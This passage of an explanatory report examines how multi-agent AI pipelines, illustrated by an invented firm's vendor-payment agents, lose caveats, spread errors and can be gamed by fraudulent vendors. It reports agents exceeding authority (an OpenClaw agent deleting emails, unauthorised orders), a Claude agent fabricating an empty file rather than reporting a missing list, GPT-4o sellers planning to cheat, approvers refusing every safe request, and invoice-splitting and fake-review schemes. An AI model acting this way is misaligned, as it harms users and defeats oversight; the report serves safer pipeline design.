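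Hu next tested whether ordinary processing removes the marker. Five models summarised notes, and five compressed them for storage in an agent's memory. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then judged whether the meaning of "unverified" had survived. It was missing from 10% to 13% of the summaries, and the smallest model wrote nearly all of those. Compression removed it far more often, from 36% of the time for Mistral-7B to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. Yet Llama kept it in all 12 of its summaries, so a model that summarises carefully may still be a poor choice for writing short entries in a vendor record.

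In the full pipeline, one model summarised the note, another compressed it and a third approved or refused the action. Depending on the approver, 0% to 5% of risky actions were approved with the marker intact, and 57% to 81% after the pipeline had processed the notes. With the marker intact, the three approvers also refused an average of 68% of 16 routine, safe requests, and Qwen2.5-14B refused all of them. After processing, they refused none. The marker made the approvers more cautious about everything without helping them tell safe requests from risky ones.

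A better summariser fixed only part of the problem. When Hu replaced the first model with Llama-3.1-8B, the summaries kept the wording about verification in 98% of cases instead of 59%, but two approvers still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. The summaries often stated the authorisation first and put the caveat in a separate sentence at the end. Naming the source of a claim was also no substitute for saying that it was unverified. With "requester-reported" in place of "unverified", Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of risky actions. A note saying that a vendor "reports" owning its bank account may do little to stop a payment.

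### Why a suspicious approver is not enough

Hu tested one remedy on six models by telling the approver that authorisation counts only if someone has verified it. With this instruction, removing the marker no longer mattered for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, but it mattered more for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama-3.1-8B began refusing many safe requests that did have verified authorisation.

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, found a similar problem with an expense-approval agent whose memory contained an inflated figure for the remaining budget. When the memory stated the figure as fact, all five models tested made the wrong decision about two thirds of the time. Adding a remark that nobody had reconciled the figure cut this rate to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but made no difference for GPT-4o-mini. An instruction to distrust the figure and escalate reduced the rate to 0–6%.

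The same behavior is unhelpful when the memory is correct. In a parallel test on requests for computer access, Kwon gave the models accurate records with the same kind of warning, and all five escalated every request. At the invented firm, this would mean a $40 review for every invoice and no benefit from the score.

The instruction fails because it adds no information about which claims are sound. Once verified and unverified claims look alike, the approver can only trust both or reject both. Giving the approver a second source worked better. Three of the models made every decision correctly, without escalating, when they could look up access rights in a reliable directory. However, Kwon designed the directory to be accurate, and a real company register or bank check can be wrong.

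Keeping the speaker's tentative wording in memory also helped. When Kwon told the model that writes the memory to do this, wrongly granted requests fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on statements that were confident to begin with.

### Do larger models keep the caveats?

Hu's main tests used small models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the two hosted models were also modest, so these exact percentages shouldn't be applied to the strongest models now on sale. Evidence from larger models suggests that they understand stated doubt better but can still delete it.

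In Kwon's access tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never granted a request when someone was described as "probably" an administrator, while several smaller models sometimes did. When the word was "reportedly", Sonnet granted as many requests as it did on a flat statement. In 18 of 19 cases, it mentioned the weak evidence in its written reasoning but still granted the request. GPT-5.4 did so only 5% of the time.

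*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what larger models lose when summarising. It studies compaction, in which an agent running out of room replaces its working history with a summary. In one programming task, the agents had three rules against cheating. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 of them per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51, although they were told to keep constraints in the summary. The losses grew with repeated summaries, from an average of about one missing rule in the first to nearly two in the tenth.

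In 44 real programming sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped 6% of the requirements for what to build, about 36% of the instructions on how to work, and 37% of the instructions on what to leave alone. An agent needs the requirements to continue but can carry on without the other instructions. A warning such as "the bank account is unconfirmed" resembles those other instructions, because the payment agent can finish its task without it.

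An OpenClaw agent lost an instruction this way in February 2026. Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until told. The size of the inbox triggered compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," Yue wrote in a post that the programmer Simon Willison quoted. According to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

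In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), Ying, Wu and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent tested how such a loss affects purchasing agents. The agents had a legitimate procurement task but no authority to place a binding order. The researchers ran five models five times each. When the summary of earlier work left out the limits on the agent's authority, the agent placed an unauthorised order in 80% of runs. When an equally compressed summary kept the limits, it never did. The researchers removed the limits deliberately, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how often such losses happen.

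### A handoff record for the two vendors

The invented firm could replace the bare score with a record that keeps the missing information. For the two vendors that score 82, it might look like this:

| Field | First vendor | Second vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 82 | 82 |
| Range over 20 runs | 81 to 84 | 55 to 82 |
| Evidence | Links to the register entry and bank records | Link to the vendor's questionnaire |
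| Checked | Legal name against the register; account holder against bank records | Nothing |
| Not checked | Ability to do the work | Legal name, account holder, all answers |
| Date of score | 3 March | 3 March |
| Expiry | 3 September, or any change of bank account | 3 September, or any change of bank account |
| Permitted use | Automatic payment up to $18,500 | Deciding which documents to request |

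The payment agent could compare the bottom of the range with the cut-off and check the expiry date and permitted use. The second vendor would fail because the bottom of its range, 55, is below the cut-off of 80, and because its score isn't valid for payments. The rack-inspection company would also fail, because the scoring agent's remark about its bank account would be listed under "Not checked", which would block automatic payment.

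No study covered here tested a complete record like this, on vendor payments or anything else. Several tested parts of it.

There is fairly good evidence that labelled fields help preserve doubt when a model shortens a note. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 claims in two forms, with the source and degree of certainty either in labelled fields or in brackets after the claim. Two models then compressed the notes heavily, in one setting fitting eight into 25 words. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the doubt in 30% of the labelled notes and 14% of the bracketed ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it in 56% and 41%. Kwon then published a prediction and repeated the test on Haiku with 60 new claims, and the gap was again about 16 percentage points. Making the bracketed notes longer didn't help.

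Even so, Haiku dropped the doubt from most of the labelled notes. In Hu's tests, the better format depended on the model. When Qwen2.5-7B summarised a note, the unverified status survived at least 85% of the time as a field in JSON, a common format for structured data, and at most 25% of the time as prose. With Llama-3.1-8B, it survived 10% of the time as a field and always as prose. A firm therefore shouldn't send the record through a model that may rewrite it. Hu recommends that systems carry the status separately, attached to the specific claim, and that the approver read it directly. Hu didn't build such a system, but Mastercard's payment agents use stored variables for card details, and these could protect the status too.

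When a model has to write part of the record, software can compare the result with its source. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) released a checker that looks for lost hedges, names and dates. On 44 notes from real memory systems, it caught 95% of the faulty ones, though about one warning in four was false. On a set of deliberately unusual phrasings, it caught only 58%. The need for such a checker depends on the material. Lost doubt or attribution accounted for 55% of the faulty notes made from hearsay in conversations, but only 7% of those made from business emails. Formal onboarding documents may be closer to the emails, but a scoring agent's remarks about what it couldn't confirm are full of the kind of hedges that get lost.

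Links to the original evidence also have some support. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Lossy to Verified*, built a memory that answers from summaries and reads the unaltered originals when a summary isn't enough. It answered 85.1% of questions about long conversations correctly, against 87.3% for a system that always read the originals, and it processed 54% less text. The procurement test is encouraging for the permitted-use field, but a written limit doesn't guarantee that agents will obey it. In a wider set of tasks, Ying and colleagues found that agents that could clearly see their limits still overstepped them in 9% of runs when a forbidden action was available.

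The range and the expiry date remain proposals. Shi and colleagues showed that information about wavering can reach a later program, but they didn't test whether a range of scores prevents bad payments. The evidence on expiry so far shows the problem but doesn't test the solution. In *Manufactured Confidence*, two commercial memory products stored an administrator's role that was once true but didn't record that it had ended. An agent using those memories wrongly granted 69% of requests with one product and 75% with the other. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends tracking how long information in an agent's memory is valid and whether it conflicts with other information, but it doesn't test the idea.

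The sample record would also handle conflicting evidence badly. In Kwon's tests, labelled fields did worst when two sources disagreed, because each claim could cite only one source. If the register lists one owner and the bank lists another, the record needs a separate entry for each, though Kwon has not tested this fix.

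## Do later agents catch an earlier agent's mistake?

Even a full handoff record can contain a mistake. Suppose the scoring agent matches the rack-inspection company to another firm's entry in the company register, records the check as done and returns a score of 86. The record looks complete, so the invented firm depends on a later agent to notice the error.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, uses the term "cascading reliability failure" for an error that one agent makes and the next accepts as valid input. The error spreads unnoticed, and its consequences often grow at each step. This is more likely when agents hand over free text, when they share a model and therefore its blind spots, or when nobody checks the final result against the original task. The invented firm meets at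 least the last condition, because its payment agent compares the invoice with the order and the receipt, but no agent checks again whether the company is genuine.

### Does a wrong first answer survive?

Reid and colleagues write that later agents correct only a small fraction of earlier errors. They cite an experiment by Barrak (2025) in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*. A planner answered a multiple-choice question, an executor answered it again after reading the planner's answer, and a critic read both answers and gave the final one. All three had the question. Barrak tested different combinations of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 questions.

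Barrak counted a repair when an agent replaced a wrong answer with a right one, and a harm when it did the reverse. Repair rates ranged from 1.3% to 10.0%, depending on the model and its role, and harm rates from 0.25% to 1.9%. But Barrak doesn't make clear whether the repair rates are shares of all questions or only of those the earlier agent got wrong. If they are shares of all questions, a low rate may just mean the earlier agent got few questions wrong.

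The accuracy figures are easier to interpret. These are for the pipelines that began with GPT-4o, the weakest planner:

| Questions | GPT-4o's first answer | After two more GPT-4o agents | After Claude, then Gemini | Gemini working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 71.4% | 71.4% | 80.6% | 84.5% |
| Programming | 89.0% | 89.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Standardised exams | 59.5% | 77.2% | 90.9% | 92.4% |

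On logic and programming, adding two more copies of GPT-4o did not change accuracy, so any mistakes they fixed were offset by mistakes they introduced. Adding Claude and Gemini instead cut the number of wrong answers by about a third on logic, three quarters on the exams and more than nine tenths on programming. However, Gemini alone did at least as well on all three tests. The later agents probably helped because they could solve the questions themselves. A payment agent can judge a vendor for itself only if it has the evidence as well as the score.

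Barrak also found that a structured handoff raised accuracy by up to 36 percentage points over a pipeline that passed on bare answers. The largest gain was with three Claude agents on the programming questions, where accuracy rose from 61.4% to 97.6%. Most of that gain can't have come from agents catching mistakes, because in the structured pipelines Claude's first answers to these questions were right 96.1% of the time before any other agent had seen them.

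### How a false figure becomes harder to find

In Barrak's experiment, every agent could go back to the question. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied a pipeline in which each agent saw only the previous agent's text. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst agent calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned the results into a short report, and a reviewer checked the report for internal consistency. After the researcher's step, Singh and Pawar planted 346 false figures across 140 questions. They raised or lowered dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

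They then had GPT-4o look for suspicious figures without giving it the filings. It caught 72.0% of the false figures in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in the reviewer's. Nearly all the decline came before the reviewer's step. In their illustration, a false cost of $71.2 billion becomes an 8.3% increase in the analyst's work, and the writer then attributes the increase to supply-chain problems. A checker that reads only the writer's explanation has to work back from it to find the false figure.

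Singh and Pawar model this as a Markov process, a series of states in which the next state depends only on the current one. A false claim begins as a raw fact, becomes a derived figure, then part of a narrative, and ends up "invisible" once the reviewer has approved it. To measure the transitions, they ran a pipeline of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents and put a simple program at each of the three handoffs to compare figures with the correct ones. The share of false figures that escaped was 24.6% at the first handoff, 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third. The model multiplies these rates to predict how many survive to the end:

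0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

The measured share was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar say the gap arose because the program failed to match figures that agents had rounded or written in another format.

The 89.3% probably overstates how hard it is to detect a false claim in a narrative. All three rates are shares of the original 346 errors, but only about a quarter of those errors were still in the text by the third handoff. The third check flagged only 10.7% of the original total, but that was more than 40% of the errors that remained.

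Repeating the check added little. The first check missed 85 errors, and the two later checks together caught only five. If the three checks had failed for unrelated reasons, the later ones would have caught many more.

Singh and Pawar also compared checks at different points in the pipeline. With no checks, 60.7% of the false figures remained in the final report. With a single check after the last agent, 58.4% remained, and with a check at every handoff, 16.2% did. The single check had little effect largely because of the experiment's design. The checking program could flag a false figure, but no agent was left to correct the report, so the figure still counted as remaining. In a separate experiment, a similar program detected 67.1% of the false figures in the final text.

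A late warning is more useful in a payment pipeline, because it can still stop the payment. But a score of 86 contains even less of the original evidence than a written report does, so the hypothetical firm should check the register entry and the account holder against their sources before the scoring agent uses them.

The program had a list of the right answers, which the firm would often lack. A bank may be able to confirm who holds an account, but no database records whether a new vendor will do the work. Correction also failed more often than detection. In about a third of the cases the program caught, the next agent dropped the false figure but didn't use the correct one.

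### When passing work along reduces errors

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, report what looks like the opposite result. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. They split each answer into single claims and scored the answer from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning that reference facts gave its claims less support. In three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. Of the claims they tracked from one agent to the next, agents corrected 35.2%, weakened 19.4% and made 7.3% worse.

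The agents in the two studies had different information to draw on. Jamshidi and colleagues gave each agent the original question and all the earlier answers, on topics that models know from training. A model can correct a false statement about photosynthesis from memory, but not one about a small company's bank account. Singh and Pawar's unchecked pipeline is therefore the closer match to the invented firm. Even there, about 40% of the false figures disappeared, so later agents removed some errors in both studies.

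The improvement in *Hallucination Cascade* also comes partly from the choice of models. In the main runs, GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama-3-70B, which tended to score better, always went third. When the researchers changed the order, the final score ranged from 0.263 with Llama last to 0.338 with GPT-5.3 last. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it went first, so it benefited from seeing other agents' work, but by less than the main result suggests.

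Factual accuracy fell slightly along the chain, from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because agents deleted or wrongly "corrected" true statements. A single model with retrieved documents reached 0.815. For the invented firm, giving one agent better evidence may help more than adding a second agent.

### Why a second checker repeats the first one's mistake

Suppose the firm adds a second agent to check each vendor that reaches the cut-off. The benefit depends on how often this agent misses frauds that the scoring agent missed. That rate can be much higher than its miss rate on frauds in general, because the scoring agent has already rejected the easy cases.

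Two fraudulent vendors a year pass the firm's scoring agent. If the second agent misses 10% of them, 0.2 a year get through, or one every five years. If it reads the first agent's score of 86, checks less carefully as a result and misses 80%, 1.6 a year get through.

Singh and Pawar's results include an example between these extremes. They gave several models the same 346 planted errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 95 and Qwen3.5 missed 45, or 13%. If the two models' misses had been unrelated, Qwen would have missed about 12 of the 95 that Gemini missed. It missed 30, or 32%, although neither model saw the other's answers.

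| Second check | Share it misses of the frauds that passed | Frauds left a year | Loss at $18,500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors unrelated to the first agent's | 10% | 0.2 | $3,700 |
| Errors overlap as much as Gemini's and Qwen's | 32% | 0.63 | about $11,700 |
| Reads the first score and mostly follows it | 80% | 1.6 | $29,600 |

Even the worst of these improves on the $37,000 the firm would lose with no second check. The greater risk is that the firm trusts the second check too much and raises its approval limit as a result. If the firm believes the second check misses 10%, the formula gives a limit of about $186,000 (assuming the check stops no honest vendors), but if the check really misses 80%, the limit should be about $23,300.

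Agents that check each other's work can all miss the same error if they share a source. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies a pipeline that reads safety information about chemicals. One agent finds the chemical's page in a European register, a second turns the page into images, and a third reads off the official hazard statements. Running the third agent on three different models and taking a majority vote can correct a misreading but not a wrong page, because all three models receive the same one. Likewise, a vote among three agents that assess a vendor can't correct for forged accounts if all three rely on them.

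Tunctürk and colleagues write the chance that such a vote fails as

F = v + (1 − v) × Φ

where v is the chance that the voting step itself fails and Φ is the chance that at least two of the three agents are wrong. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of frauds for unrelated reasons. Then Φ is 2.8%. If half of each checker's misses come from a cause that affects all three at once, such as a forged document, Φ rises to 5.8%. A faulty voting step is worse still. If v is 5%, F is 7.7% even when the checkers' errors are unrelated, and adding more checkers can never bring it below 5%.

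Their own test covered nine substances, with about ten runs per model on each. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 87 runs, and a small Qwen model failed in 30 of 90. The majority vote failed once in 90 runs, so it protected against the weakest model's mistakes but was not clearly better than the best model. Nine substances are too few for reliable rates. The one failed vote occurred after a server error removed Gemini's answer and one of the two remaining models left out a hazard statement. A payment pipeline therefore needs a rule for when a checker doesn't respond, and the safe rule is to hold the payment.

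Using different models removes only part of the overlap in errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites results from 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater between models from the same developer and between pairs of accurate models, so switching to more accurate models may not make their remaining errors more independent.

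The overlap was even higher in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the majority often outvoted it. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) describes a similar pattern in finance, where models tended to agree on trading signals even though they answered separately.

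In most of these tests, models answered the same question in parallel. One study cited in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* leaves open whether errors overlap as much when one model checks another's answer. The overlap between Gemini and Qwen is somewhat closer to the invented firm's case, since both models were checking another agent's work for errors.

The second agent is less likely to catch a mistake if it sees the first agent's score. Models tend to conform to answers they are given, and *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* notes that small models do so the most. A firm that uses a small model as its second checker should be especially careful to hide the first score from it.

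### When a second agent does help

The best reason to add an agent is that it can use different evidence. If the scoring agent relies on documents from the vendor, the second agent could ask the bank for the account holder's name and look up the company's phone number in an independent directory. A forged document would then mislead only the scoring agent.

The second agent should reach its own verdict before it sees the first agent's. Reid and colleagues recommend this for groups of agents that vote, along with varying the order in which they contribute. The second agent also needs to be able to do the whole assessment alone. In Barrak's pipelines, Gemini could correct a wrong answer from GPT-4o because it could usually solve the question alone, while adding two more copies of GPT-4o often did not help.

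Choosing different models brings a smaller benefit. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared majority votes by diverse groups of models with votes by other groups of similar ability. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, with about 0.9 fewer per 100 questions on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and 4.3 fewer per 100 on the much harder Humanity's Last Exam. On that exam, they also left 5.5 more questions per 100 without a majority answer and got slightly fewer right. That trade-off is often acceptable in a payment pipeline, because a person can review an invoice on which the agents disagree.

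The second agent's objection must also be able to stop the payment. A warning in the vendor record can't do this if the payment agent reads only the score.

### A cascade among agents from different companies

Reid and colleagues describe a real cascade from mid-2025 in which a mixture of models didn't help. It happened in the AI Village, a public experiment where agents built on several companies' models share files and a group chat. Four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file, named as if it were an exported mailing list, rather than report that the list was missing.

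From then on, agents that found the file took it as proof that the list existed. The four agents spent four days searching for its contents, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Claude Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox. Each agent had spent more than eight hours on the search before a person ended it.

The agents wasted time and made no payments, but a vendor record could spread an error in the same way. If one agent writes "bank account confirmed" in the record, a second may cite the record, and a third may count the record and the citation as two confirmations. Reid and colleagues suggest marking each shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it. That would have distinguished Sonnet's empty file from a list that someone had found.

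### Estimating which agent was wrong

*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called Interaction-Effect Propagation. After a run, it estimates the probability that each agent's output was wrong. A firm that can't recheck every step might use these estimates to decide which steps to check first.

The method works along the chain from the first agent. Each agent gets a starting estimate, b, based on signals such as how uncertain it said it was. The estimate is in log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the probability of being wrong divided by the probability of being right. A trained program then reads the exchange between the sending agent and the receiving agent and produces two adjustments. One, δ₀, applies if the sender was right, and the other, δ₁, applies if the sender was wrong. Since nobody knows which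 is true, the method weights them by r, the estimated probability that the sender was wrong:

log-odds that the receiver is wrong = b + (1 − r) × δ₀ + r × δ₁

Suppose the payment agent's starting estimate is −2, which corresponds to a 12% risk of error, and the adjustments are −0.5 and +1.5. If the scoring agent has a 30% chance of being wrong, the sum is −1.9, so the payment agent's risk is 13%. If the scoring agent has an 80% chance of being wrong, the sum is −0.9 and the risk is 29%. This risk becomes r for the next agent in the chain.

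In PropUQ-MAS, an earlier method, a less reliable sender can never lower the receiver's estimated risk. Interaction-Effect Propagation allows this because δ₁ can be negative. This might happen if the text of the exchange suggests that the receiver noticed and corrected a mistake.

Ganguly and colleagues tested the method on four-agent systems that answered mathematics, medical and general questions. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a wrong output above a right one. For the final agent, the method's AUROC was about 0.05 higher on average than that of a program that read only the receiver's output. In sequential pipelines, carrying the estimated risk along the whole chain, instead of using only the sender's own signals, raised AUROC from 0.631 to 0.655. A method that ranks outputs correctly about two times in three could help a firm choose which payments to review first,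 but it is much too weak to decide which ones to approve.

The results also may not carry over to a firm's pipeline. All the agents ran on small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In a sequential pipeline using the largest model, PropUQ-MAS did better on all three question sets when it used either of two common uncertainty signals. The invented firm's pipeline is sequential and would probably use a much larger model.

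Timing is a smaller obstacle. The method needs the receiver's output, so it can't warn the payment agent before that agent decides, but the firm could run it before sending the instruction to the bank. The training data are harder to get, because the program learns from past runs in which someone has marked each agent's output as right or wrong. A firm with two known frauds a year has almost no examples of the errors that matter most.

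### Testing a chain with planted errors

The firm can produce its own examples by planting errors, as Singh and Pawar did. They changed the figures by program, used a fixed random seed so that others could repeat the test, and logged each change. Nobody has to wait for a real fraud, and the tester knows exactly which values are false. The invented firm could adapt the procedure like this:

1. Copy the pipeline into a test environment where the payment agent can issue instructions but no money moves.
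2. Select vendors that the firm knows well and make two copies of each record. Change one item in the second copy, such as the score or the name of the account holder.
3. Run both copies. At each handoff, note whether the false item is still there and whether any agent has questioned it.
4. Count how many of the altered records lead to a payment and how many of the unaltered ones go to review.
5. Repeat the test with the error planted at a later step.

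The unaltered copies are essential because a pipeline that refuses every invoice would catch every planted error. Where the error is planted determines which agent is tested. A false account holder planted before scoring tests whether the scoring agent compares the vendor's claims with the bank's records. A score changed from 62 to 86 after scoring tests whether the payment agent notices that the score doesn't fit the evidence.

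To test whether a second checker is independent, a firm can give it the same vendor file without the first agent's score, with a score of 40 and with a score of 86, and repeat this for many vendors. If the checker's verdicts follow the score, it is partly copying the first agent, and the firm shouldn't count it as a separate check.

The planted errors need to be believable. In Singh and Pawar's tests, four models caught 71% to 98% of the false percentages but only 49% to 86% of the false dollar amounts, because the changed percentages were often obviously implausible. They didn't test changes of less than 5%, which would probably be harder to catch. For the invented firm, replacing a 79 with an 86 is a more useful test than replacing a 5 with a 100.

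A test also needs enough cases. If 10 of 100 planted errors lead to a payment, the true rate for errors of that kind could be from about 5% to 18%. Even with a precise rate, the firm can't set the approval limit from planted errors alone, because they don't show how often such errors arise in practice.

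## How can a vendor get a score it does not deserve?

Unlike a planted error, which stays where the tester put it, a dishonest vendor looks for weak points and adapts. At the invented firm, a vendor whose score rises from 79 to 80 can collect up to $18,500 per invoice without anyone reviewing it, so a fraudster gains far more from that point than from any other.

Colombia's welfare system is an example of how a score with a cut-off can be manipulated. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found a sharp break in the distribution of households' scores exactly at the eligibility threshold. The break appeared around the time local officials received the scoring formula, and was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive.

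The invented firm could look for a similar break at 80, but it has far fewer cases. If about 27 vendors normally score exactly 80 and ten fraudsters join them, the count rises to 37. Chance alone would produce a count that high about one year in 25. Keeping the cut-off secret is also weak protection, because a vendor can send invoices of different sizes and see which ones the firm pays overnight. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) assumes that attackers know the rules, and a firm should make the same assumption.

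### Forged records, stolen accounts and split invoices

The most direct way is to submit false evidence. Vasudevan warns in *Know Your Enemy*, a 2026 talk for auditors, that fraudsters can now automate the creation of shell companies, complete with documents and invoices. In one example with made-up data, two vendors registered two days apart at neighbouring units in the same building. Their tax numbers differ by 14, and the same employee approved both. Either record might pass alone, so a scoring agent has to compare each new vendor with the others on file.

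A vendor's own AI agent may also invent evidence without being told to. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had language models write product listings in a simulated market. Under competitive pressure, models instructed to be honest still invented product features at rates of 63% to 80%. An agent filling in an onboarding questionnaire to win a contract could face similar pressure, though Yang and colleagues tested only listings. Vendor documents can also contain hidden instructions meant to influence the agent that reads them.

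An attacker who takes over an honest vendor's email account can use the score the vendor has already earned. The attacker asks the firm to send future payments to a new bank account, and the vendor's score of 95 helps the attacker get paid. The score may still describe the vendor accurately, which is why the sample handoff record expires when the bank account changes.

A vendor with a passing score can also avoid review by splitting a large charge into smaller invoices. In another of Vasudevan's examples, a vendor sends four invoices of $9,750 to $9,900 within six days to a company with a $10,000 limit, and collects $39,300 without review. The company's policy treats three or more invoices near the limit within 14 days as suspicious, but a fraudster who knows this can send only two every 14 days. The policy also repeatedly flags an honest vendor that charges a fixed weekly fee near the limit.

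### Fake reviewers in a public register

When vendors have no good reputation to steal, some invent one through a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. Reid and colleagues describe how such a party can fabricate a record that another agent then trusts.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, looked for this in ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents and publishing feedback about them on blockchains (shared public ledgers). They collected every registration and piece of feedback on three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May, for a total of 173,473 agents and 155,300 pieces of feedback. Most of the agents were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that declared at least one service.

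The register stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can open another account and rate the agents from there. To find fake reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced which account had first sent money to each reviewer's account. If several reviewers' funding led back to the same source, they flagged those reviewers as a coordinated group. The flagged groups included about 74% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59% on BNB Smart Chain and 91% on Base.

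A shared source of money doesn't prove that one person controls the accounts, since a company might open accounts for many unrelated customers. But the reviewers' behaviour is further evidence. One source on Ethereum funded nine reviewers, who wrote 90 pieces of feedback about just three agents and gave a score of 100 in 89% of them.

The researchers then removed the flagged feedback and recalculated the scores. On Ethereum, the median score drop was 15.9 points among the 144 agents that had a valid file, a declared service and some unflagged feedback left. A drop of that size would take the rack-inspection company from 86 to 70. Among all 164 Ethereum agents with both flagged and unflagged feedback, the median drop was 11.0 points. The flagged reviewers had concentrated on agents that looked ready for use. They had reviewed 81% of the rated agents with a valid file and a service, compared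 with 26% of all rated agents.

Removing flagged reviewers' feedback on Base raised the median score by only 0.2 points, but it left 86.8% of rated agents with no feedback. Those reviewers had written 92.6% of the feedback there and had spread it almost evenly across agents, even those with no registration file. A buyer would therefore be wrong to subtract 15.9 points from every score on Base, because most of those scores were based entirely on flagged feedback.

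Faking a score is cheap because the register's standard summary is a plain average. Suppose an agent has n ratings averaging m, and the highest possible rating is M. The number of top ratings needed to lift its average to a target T is

k = n × (T − m) ÷ (M − T), rounded up.

An agent with four ratings averaging 70 needs two ratings of 100 to raise its average to 80. On each blockchain, the median agent needed only one rating of 100 to reach 90, at a typical cost of $0.055 on Ethereum and $0.0027 on Base. The register also accepts values far outside 0 to 100, so a rival could cut the average of an agent with 1,552 ratings from 99.9 to zero by submitting a single rating of about −155,000.

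Asking reviewers for proof of payment didn't help, because the register never checks it. On Base, Xiong and colleagues flagged 92.6% of the feedback that declared such proof, the same share as for feedback without evidence. The sums at stake were small. Among agents on Base with payments the researchers could trace, the median had received $0.70. The study doesn't establish whether anyone lost money by trusting a manipulated score.

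### Sellers that behave well until it pays to cheat

Genuine reviews can still mislead, because a seller can earn a good record and then exploit it. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on eBay, which found that negative feedback about sellers rose by 44% before they left the site.

The researchers tested whether AI sellers would do the same in a simulated market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o. They ran the market five times, for ten rounds each. A good product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, while a poor one cost $2 and sold for $3. A seller that passed off a poor product as a good one made $6, compared with $4 for selling a good one. Buyers discovered the true quality after paying and then gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

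The sellers answered questions about their plans before they acted. All of them intended to exploit the end of the market, when a bad rating could no longer hurt them. About 63% intended to escape a bad record by returning under a new identity, and 43% intended to cheat before any ratings appeared. In addition, 23% planned to build a reputation on cheap goods and cheat on expensive ones.

The simulated sellers cheated less than their answers suggest. About 46 of 357 sales per run (13%) were counterfeits, even though cheating was always more profitable. Every product sold whatever the seller's rating, so bad ratings didn't reduce sales. The simulation shows that GPT-4o can identify these weaknesses, but not how well ratings deter fraud when buyers act on them.

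In a second version, sellers could offer a warranty by staking $8 on the claim that a product was good. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1, and the seller lost the $8 if it was false. If buyers challenge a share q of false claims, a cheating seller earns 6 − 8q dollars on average, which is less than the $4 an honest seller earns once q exceeds a quarter. Counterfeits fell to 14 of 462 sales per run, or 3%, and sellers' profits and buyers' gains rose.

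Warranties helped less when the researchers told sellers about a price war. The average number of counterfeits was 8.0 with warranties and 9.8 without, a small difference given how much the runs varied. When the pressure came from higher fees or debt, warranties almost eliminated cheating. Sellers could also message each other in these tests, and even without warranties they cheated far less than in the main experiment. The results therefore aren't directly comparable with those of the main experiment.

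A warranty would be expensive for the invented firm's small suppliers. If the firm detects half of all fake inspections and can't recover the money it has paid, a deposit would have to exceed $36,000 to make a fake $18,000 invoice unprofitable. An honest inspection company might not be able to set aside that much for an $18,000 job.

### When the firm's own payments become evidence

A vendor can use the cheap-goods strategy on the invented firm if the firm's scores rise with payment history. Suppose a vendor starts at 74 and gains 2 points for every paid invoice. It sells the firm safety signs in three orders of $300 each and delivers them all. Then it starts sending fake invoices:

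| Invoice | Amount | Approved by | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300 | Clerk | 76 |
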